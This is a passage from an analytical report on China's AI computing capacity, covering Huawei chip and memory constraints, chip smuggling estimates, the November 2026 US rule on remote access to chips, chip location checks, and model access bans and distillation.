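More optimistic forecasts depend on memory. If SMIC made two million good dies a month and Huawei had HBM for all of them, it could produce 12 million Ascend 950s a year, or about a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 computing power. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, when Nvidia will be making nearly a hundred million. It breaks the gap into two factors:

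gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times (73 × 2.7) what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. In 2028, it is about 100 times (11 × 9). China's memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei gains little ground from the extra memory. In a very optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

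Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), it is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, which is higher than a B300's. But each chip will need as much memory as two or three 950DTs, so while memory is scarce, Huawei will have to make fewer chips in order to make better ones.

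### The controls on memory and machines

Washington has licensed sales of the H200 to some Chinese buyers, even though each chip carries 141 GB of a type of HBM that American rules forbid companies to export to China separately. Smuggling is another way around the HBM control, but it would have to grow enormously to matter. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's.

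The restrictions on chipmaking equipment affect both memory and logic chips. They have kept SMIC from moving to denser chips, but many apply only to particular companies and factories. RAND reports that blacklisted Chinese firms built physical bridges from their plants to neighboring ones that could still import advanced equipment.

Huawei is also working on a technique that needs fewer of the restricted machines. It plans to bond two logic dies face to face, which fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimeter in its first phone chip made this way. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, and China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, which makes some of them, rose from 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and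 hotter. In Epoch AI's example, half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict chipmaking machines. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026), it targets immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind ASML still sells to China, which use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The bill would also restrict support for machines already in China and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

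The restrictions on support could have the larger effect. SMIC already has the machines it uses to make Ascends, but it needs spare parts and engineers to keep them running. Memory makers use similar machines, so the bill could also slow CXMT's production of HBM. But the bill would first harm ASML, the largest technology company in the Netherlands, a US ally. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and five other EU countries, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch position. The dispute is real, though Chinese state media have an interest in reporting it. The present controls on machines work only because the Netherlands and Japan take part.

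The bill's prospects are uncertain. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July lawmakers moved three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill. The White House sent Congress comments on measures of this kind in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) suggests the companies may not learn the outcome until next year.

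### Why inference moves to Chinese chips first

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. They must repeatedly combine their results before any can continue, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. In inference, a small group of chips can serve its users independently of other groups. If one group fails, the operator sends its users to another.

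Huawei's software adds to the difficulty. CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is years behind, and training uses far more of CANN than inference does. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Getting a finished model to run is easier, and once engineers have done it for an open-weight model, every operator can use their work.

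The hardware gap is also narrower for inference. A B300 has nearly seven times the TPP of a 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. Huawei makes up for part of the remaining gap by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends in one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's equivalent. The larger network suits mixture-of-experts models because the operator can spread the model over many chips, so each holds and reads fewer weights. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, that is over 384,000 Ascends.

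Several well-known Chinese models already run on Ascends. Huawei had DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp running on them the day it was released in September 2025. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg broadcast, reports that DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training as well as inference. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends in 2025. Training on Ascends is therefore possible, but no laboratory has yet produced a frontier model that way. Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips, which will be a better test.

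Test-time scaling consists mostly of writing output, the part of inference for which China has the fewest suitable chips. Half of the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 are 950PRs, which it designed for reading prompts. Most of the others use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. In a late-2024 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, then at RAND, said the HBM ban would probably limit deployment more than training, although he didn't think the official documents gave that as a reason.

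### How many AI workers a country can run

Heim drew the broader conclusion that a country's total supply of chips matters more if models need more computing to give good answers. He argued that a country with ten times as many chips as a rival has, in effect, ten times as many AI "employees". RAND made the same argument in 2025, comparing chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try out many new designs.

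The argument can be put as a simple division:

AI workers = tokens the country's chips can generate per second ÷ tokens each worker needs per second

Suppose a chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and an AI agent needs 100. Each chip then supports 20 agents, and a million chips support 20 million. If the agents have to reason ten times as long to do the same job, the million chips support only two million. The same chips also have to run the experiments researchers use to improve their models. Heim described how a shortage can perpetuate itself, because a company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less revenue and data and so has less to invest in its next model.

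The disadvantages of weaker models and fewer chips multiply for a country under chip controls. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, and Chinese models need twice as many tokens for the same work, the United States can do fourteen times as much work.

But the division treats every AI worker as equally useful. A government or company that is short of chips will use them for the most valuable work first, so a country with a seventh of the computing power may get much more than a seventh of the benefit. A shortage is therefore unlikely to stop a military planning system or a team searching for software flaws, and would sooner affect customer service, office work and less urgent research. The argument also assumes that people want the extra capacity. In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting AI chips was then reportedly cheaper in China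 than in the United States, which would be surprising if the shortage were severe.

### How large China's share is

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts the chips Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, for a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate based on customs records and Chinese production.

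| Estimate | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | Each country's total capacity | 12% | 77% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that companies own, without smuggled ones | just over 5% | not given |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China or rented abroad, against 20 million H100s worldwide | about 14% | not given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where chips have ended up since 2022 | about 10% | 72% |

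The two estimates that cover both countries put US computing power at six or seven times China's. RAND's text gives the ratio as roughly ten, but its own chart doesn't support that figure. The difference between the largest sites is greater. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

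Huawei's current output is 4% of Nvidia's, but China's share of the existing stock of AI chips is well above that, because the stock includes chips that China bought, smuggled or obtained through TSMC in earlier years. Its share will fall as those chips age unless China finds new sources.

### Signs of a shortage

If the AI-workers argument is right, Chinese companies should be turning customers away and postponing research. Since early 2025, several have done so:

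- In February 2025, after R1 had made it famous, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from developers for almost three weeks because its servers were overloaded.
- Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned, and gave the supply of AI chips as the reason.
- In December 2025, DeepSeek repeated in the technical paper for its V3.2 model that computing power limited its work, as McGuire reports.
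- In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' orders took up most of his team's computing resources.
- The same month, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level. In February it raised the price by at least 30%.
- In September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough Ascends to meet demand, according to Peddie.
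- In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and recover its earlier pace in 2028. Z.ai also delayed a model. EconoTimes attributes the delays to American restrictions, citing Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research.

Rationing alone is weak evidence, because American companies do it too. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, and McGuire himself notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. The statements about research are stronger evidence. Lin contrasted his team's position with OpenAI's, saying that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing to its next generation of models. Executives have a motive to blame chips for disappointing results, but Chinese companies also have reasons not to disclose a weakness to investors.

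China's own government also contributes to the shortage. Its limits on the H200 suggest that at least part of the government is willing to accept a shortage to help China's chip industry. This counts against McGuire's view in 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips.

The delays of November 2026 came soon after BIS restricted the use of chips in foreign data centers. A new export rule can't reduce the number of chips a company already has at home, so if the rule caused the delays, the companies must have depended on foreign capacity or on chips they expected to receive.

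### Does scarcity speed up innovation?

Critics of the controls reply that shortages make Chinese engineers more efficient, as Villasenor argued about DeepSeek, and give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Epoch AI describes how those customers could help Huawei improve its hardware as well as its software, because Huawei would learn from their work on Ascends what to improve in the next chip. Chinese laboratories may also share more with Huawei than closed American ones do with their suppliers, since they publish much of their work anyway.

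The Decoder reports that Huawei has launched its own company for chipmaking machines, SiCarrier, and is building factories that could match or exceed SMIC's capacity. On November 30, 2026, Huawei began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). McGuire had thought China was unlikely to spare scarce chips for foreign markets. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026), writing for the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to hasten the move to Chinese chips but concede that they could restrict access to advanced computing power. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports a similar view among experts, who expect slower progress now and a stronger incentive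 to build Chinese chips later.

A weakness of the efficiency argument is that American companies can adopt published methods too. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save memory, they can use it on seven times as much hardware. Scarcity may make engineers concentrate on efficiency, but it also leaves them fewer chips for the experiments that lead to new methods.

The reply is stronger for domestic chips, but only over a long time horizon. China already wanted to replace foreign chips before 2022, and the controls changed how urgently its companies took part. Huawei now has a guaranteed market but doesn't yet have modern lithography or enough memory. Epoch AI expects it to remain three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Money may also become a problem. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and American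 cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors when McGuire wrote. The controls can't explain the whole revenue gap, since Chinese customers pay less for software for many reasons, but companies that can't serve more customers will find it harder to close.

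## Rented and smuggled chips, and the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't get enough chips at home can also use chips in other countries. Until November 2026 it could legally rent as many as it could pay for, and some companies have also bought smuggled chips. Distance matters little for inference because a question and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text. A user in Shanghai hardly notices whether the chip is in the same city or in Malaysia.

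### Why renting was legal

American export law applies to goods, software and technical information. A customer who rents computing capacity receives the results of a calculation and none of these, so BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying it was not an export. BIS took a similar view of programs on American servers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Foreigners could use a program over the network as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

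The October 2022 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's A100 but not from renting it. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US trade blacklist, used A100s through cloud providers and other third parties. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import the chips.

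For a time, Chinese companies could also equip their own data centers abroad. This had required a license since October 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule restated the requirement, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters were unsure what still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this left a loophole for a year, and that it is unclear how many chips were shipped through it. The guidance of May 2026 closed the loophole for new shipments, but it did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had or bar suppliers from servicing them.

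The best-known rental company, Singapore-based Megaspeed, built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Renting out the capacity was legal. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on. Sending them to China without a license would have been illegal, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of this.

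A legal rental business can make smuggling harder to detect. A company that rents chips to large Chinese customers has a good reason to order thousands of them for Malaysia, so the order itself isn't suspicious. An inspector can count the servers during a visit, but would have to return to check that they are still there.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest recent estimate, which is that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 GW would run about 1.1 million H100s. The same power would run about 800,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Even 1.1 million H100s would be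 more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

SemiAnalysis arrives at such figures partly by comparing how many AI chips leave the countries that make them with the data centers that companies report outside China. It finds far too few data centers to hold all the chips. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centers, so this method gives something closer to an upper limit than a count.

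Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan reports.

This mismatch shows only that the goods took an indirect route. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server and far more than that of an ordinary one. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States.

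The price evidence is good but not "infallible", the word Nanos and colleagues use for the public statistics. Washington licensed some H200 sales in 2026, and Chinese customs would record those chips as Taiwanese too, although they should arrive through the United States. The public figures also account for only part of the 1.5 GW total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, much of it imported directly into China. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 220,000 chips, which need 0.3 or 0.4 GW. The rest must come from earlier years, private information, or re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest channel.

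Earlier estimates were lower, but they cover shorter periods. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press reports, sellers' advertisements and other evidence to estimate that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. The Financial Times examined contracts and company records in July 2025 and found sales worth at least $1 billion in the three months after Washington blocked the H20. American prosecutors have to prove each case, so their figures are the smallest. In December 2025 they announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

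| Estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors | October 2024 to May 2025 | at least $160 million | one criminal investigation |
| Financial Times | three months of 2025 | at least $1 billion | contracts and company records |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | several kinds of indirect evidence |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | at least $11 billion | public trade statistics |
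| Nanos and colleagues | all years | over 1.5 GW, or one to two million H100-equivalents | supply-chain data, some of it private |

These estimates are compatible if smuggling grew quickly after 2024. They also fit the estimates of China's total computing power reasonably well. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's share of the world's computing power, which includes smuggled and rented chips, was about nine percentage points higher than Epoch AI's, which includes neither. If both used a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference is around 1.8 million. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of that is smuggled and how much is rented.

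Whether chips are rented or smuggled hardly matters for China's supply of inference. Smuggled chips are hard to build into a training cluster because they usually arrive in small lots and their owners can't expect support from Nvidia. But a few servers are enough to run even the largest open-weight models.

### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It controls the supply of chips to data centers based on who their customers are, and does not declare renting to be an export.

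A supplier now needs a license to send an advanced chip to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will give companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS expects suppliers and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

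The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later gives Chinese companies more access than the limit allows, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were over the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that continue without it will "face future export restrictions", which seems to threaten their supply of new chips rather than order them to turn off old ones. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese customers, so some operators may face trouble over deals they thought were legal.

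The limit covers a single data center or a group of linked ones, so an operator can't stay under it just by dividing a large cluster between several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. BIS also removed an exemption that normally lets foreign products with only a little American content escape US rules, so a server made abroad counts if it contains a covered American chip.

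Exporters need a license for any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS thinks have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports every month, so Microsoft or Amazon can keep building data centers in Malaysia without applying for each shipment, while a local competitor has to apply and wait. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories such as TSMC's, and formally withdrew the unenforced control on closed model weights.

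The rule is milder than a ban in two ways. BIS will decide on applications case by case, and it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance's video apps depend on such systems. But a chip that ranks videos can usually also run a language model, so the exemption will be hard to police unless somebody checks what software the chips are running.

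### Inference, hosted models and data centers in America

According to the official summary, the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. Further on, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "training or running" such models, and lists cyberattacks and disinformation among the dangers. The limit is the same for both uses, so a thousand H100s exceed it whether they are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

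The limit applies to a company based on where it is headquartered, regardless of where its users are. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia is subject to the limit whether it serves customers in Brazil or in China. The rule could therefore slow the foreign expansion of Chinese AI services as well as work for users at home.

Customers can also use a model without renting chips, by sending questions to one that another company runs. The summary refers only to computing power, not to hosted models. Since the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, BIS could perhaps argue that buying answers counts as indirect access. Even then, a customer would have to buy tens of billions of tokens a day to reach the limit.

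Data centers inside the United States are a larger gap. The rule applies only to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that an American factory or importer delivers to Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The American government can at least inspect the site, and a court can order it to shut down. But the company would still have the computing power the export controls are supposed to deny it.

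### What fits under 12 million TPP

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. The number is smaller for newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 racks contain 72 processors with a TPP of about 40,000 each, so four racks total about 11.5 million and a fifth would exceed the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Their combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 2,500 TB/s |
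| H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 3,600 TB/s |
| Processor in a GB200 rack | about 40,000 | 300 | 2,400 TB/s |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1,800 TB/s |

The same limit permits very different amounts of inference, because TPP leaves out memory. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, 758 H200s can generate text about twice as fast as 222 B300s. BIS also left memory out of its earlier limits, which made the H20 attractive.

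DeepSeek's own figures show what a service of this size can do. In late February 2025 it published data for one day of running V3 and R1. The models wrote 168 billion tokens on an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so the limit allows 758 of them:

168 billion × 758 ÷ 1,814 ≈ 70 billion tokens a day

The hard problem in the first section's example took 10 million tokens, so 758 chips could work on 7,000 such problems a day.

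The true number could be higher or lower. DeepSeek's chips also processed 608 billion tokens of prompts that day, more than half of them from a cache, and had to reply quickly to users. A laboratory willing to wait could use its chips more fully. On the other hand, DeepSeek's texts were only about 5,000 tokens long on average. Attempts of 100,000 tokens need much larger key-value caches, and a larger model such as Kimi K3 would probably be slower too.

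| Use of 758 H100s or H800s | How much they can do |
|---|---|
| Hard problems at 10 million tokens each | 7,000 a day |
| Runs of AISI's simulated network attack at 100 million tokens each | 700 a day |
| AI agents that write 100 tokens a second without pause | about 8,100 at once |
| The additional training that turned V3 into R1 | 8 days |
| The training of V3 | 5 months |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | over 10 years |

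The limit most constrains very large training runs. No company will spend ten years training a model that others can train in three months, and the rule on linked sites makes it hard to combine several data centers for one run. The limit also prevents a Chinese company from serving tens of millions of users from one large rented site.

The limit does little against work that is valuable in small amounts. Seven thousand hard problems a day is a lot for a team looking for software flaws or designing a weapon, and 700 full attempts on a simulated network would be more than most attackers could use. A laboratory could also give an open-weight model substantial additional training. The limit would need to be a hundred times lower to hinder the smallest projects, and it would then affect ordinary businesses that rent a server or two.

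Between these two extremes, much depends on how BIS adds up sites, because separate attempts at a problem can run in unconnected data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule links data centers by how they work together, and sharing a customer may not be enough. Twenty independent providers, each just under the limit, would have about 15,000 H100s between them, which is useful for inference but small for a whole economy. At DeepSeek's speed, a hundred million hard problems a day would need almost 11 million such chips. BIS may change how it counts sites, since the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

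### Who will enforce it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one and directed it to publish. Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appear in the previous section, told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of standing in the way of action on Megaspeed for months.

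BIS also has few people abroad. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer enforcing a shipping ban has to find out whether a server is still where it should be, but enforcing the new limit requires BIS to know how much of a data center each customer is using and who ultimately owns that customer. Both can change within hours, and only the operator routinely has this information.

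The rule is therefore meant to shift much of the enforcement to others. Suppliers and data centers must check their customers or risk losing access to American chips. Governments also have a reason to help, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025.

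This pressure seems to have worked quickly, at least on large companies. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. Suppliers may ship again once they have licenses, so the first weeks probably exaggerate the lasting effect. The rule also gives shipments already in transit until December 21 to arrive.

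According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), customers or providers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for an H800, that would rent about 240,000 chips for three years. By early November, companies had received a fraction of that number of H200s in mainland China. The $12.58 billion total suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely heavily on foreign data centers, which would help explain the delays they announced in November. But some of the canceled business may have been unrelated to China, since local companies in the five countries now need licenses too.

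### How Chinese companies may adapt

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models in China and run them abroad. This would fit the new limit, since a company can still build a training cluster at home from Ascends, older Nvidia chips and licensed H200s, and run inference in smaller blocks overseas, close to foreign customers.

Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, which gives them some reason not to rent Nvidia chips. Huawei's new overseas Ascend service could replace some of those rentals, but each Ascend chip it places abroad leaves one fewer for use in China, so the service doesn't relieve the shortage.

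If Chinese companies do move inference abroad, the US government keeps some influence over it. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the weights home and keep them after the contract ends, but one that rents chips for inference has to keep renting to get more answers. Opponents of strict cloud controls have long argued that rented chips are better for American security than smuggled or Chinese-made ones because the provider can cut off access. This argument is much stronger for inference than for training. However, the provider has to know when to cut a customer off, and a single answer, such as a working exploit, may be all the customer needed.

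### Extending the law to remote access

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would deal with remote access more directly. It would extend the law that gives BIS its powers to cover the use of a controlled item over a network. BIS could then require a license for that use, whoever owns the chip and wherever it is. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the bill to bring some foreign access to computing power in the United States under export control, and to require cloud companies to check customers' identities much as banks do.

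The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the senators behind the Senate version. In early December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among the legislation to come. The November rule has made the bill less urgent for foreign data centers, but the bill would also cover American ones, and the next administration would find a law harder to undo than a rule.

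The main objection is the cost to American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* warned that an earlier version would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. Cloud companies would lose Chinese customers, and other customers might prefer a provider that doesn't ask who owns them. The cost depends on where BIS sets the limit. Very few customers rent 758 H100s, so a bank-style check on only those customers would cost little. Checking every customer who rents a single server would cost far more, but only that would find the small projects that the present limit misses.

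### Checking where a chip is

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, is aimed at smuggling. Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Within six months of becoming law, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

The most practical method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in ordinary optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

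greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the response to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, and no other machine can respond in its place without the chip's key. Slow networks make the location estimate less precise, but it only has to be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

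Nvidia at first opposed mandatory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, argued that hidden access and remote off-switches would give hackers weaknesses to exploit. A location check needs neither, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers confirm where their chips are. Requiring such a check could also reduce Nvidia's sales. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they referred to American proposals for tracking chips. A required check would give Beijing another reason to tell companies to buy from Huawei, and might worry buyers in countries uninvolved in smuggling.

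An owner can also disconnect a chip so that it doesn't respond. BIS would then know that the chip was missing but not where it had gone. That would still be better than having one officer look for it, because inspectors could focus on buyers whose chips had stopped responding. Software could extend the check to some chips already in use, but smugglers are unlikely to install it on chips they have already moved.

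Location checks do nothing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A server in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in Beijing used it all day.

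## Withholding the models themselves: access bans, distillation and weight controls

The November 2026 rule doesn't clearly cover Chinese customers who buy answers from an American company's model, so the models' owners decide whom to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude China to keep the strongest models out of Chinese hands and to stop Chinese developers from using those models to train their own.

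### Who may use the closed models

OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another excluded country. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. These are commercial terms that each company can change, and other American developers don't have to copy them.

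Some models are off limits to most Americans too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations that would use it for defense. In November it released one underlying model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

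How much a ban achieves depends on what open-weight models can do instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An access ban can't prevent this, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. The fixes did, however, reveal where the flaws were. A ban is most useful for tasks that an open model may be unable to do at any budget, as is perhaps true of Kimi K3 and the hardest Chrome exploits. Even then, it may only help for a few months, until a better open model appears.

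A ban also adds to the effect of the chip controls. Claude runs on Anthropic's chips when it answers a question. A Chinese company that can't use Claude has to run another model on its own chips or rent some. The drawback for the United States is that American developers can no longer see what those users do.

### Turning one model's inference into another's training

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the classic method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually receives only text, so the student learns to predict the teacher's text instead. Its error on each token is:

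error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gave that token a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3, compared with 0.1 at 90%. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, as in ordinary training, except that a stronger model wrote the text.

Distillation can teach a model things that reinforcement learning can't, because the model can learn from every token of a teacher model's worked solution, even on problems it has never solved itself.

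DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation in its R1 paper, using an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. After extensive reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%. Nobody disputes that this distillation was legitimate, because DeepSeek owned R1.

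Distillation therefore gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's inference. The teacher model may need a long chain of reasoning or many attempts to solve a problem, but the student model can learn from the successful solution without repeating the search. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, though it learned from its own searches rather than another model's.

### What the American companies allege

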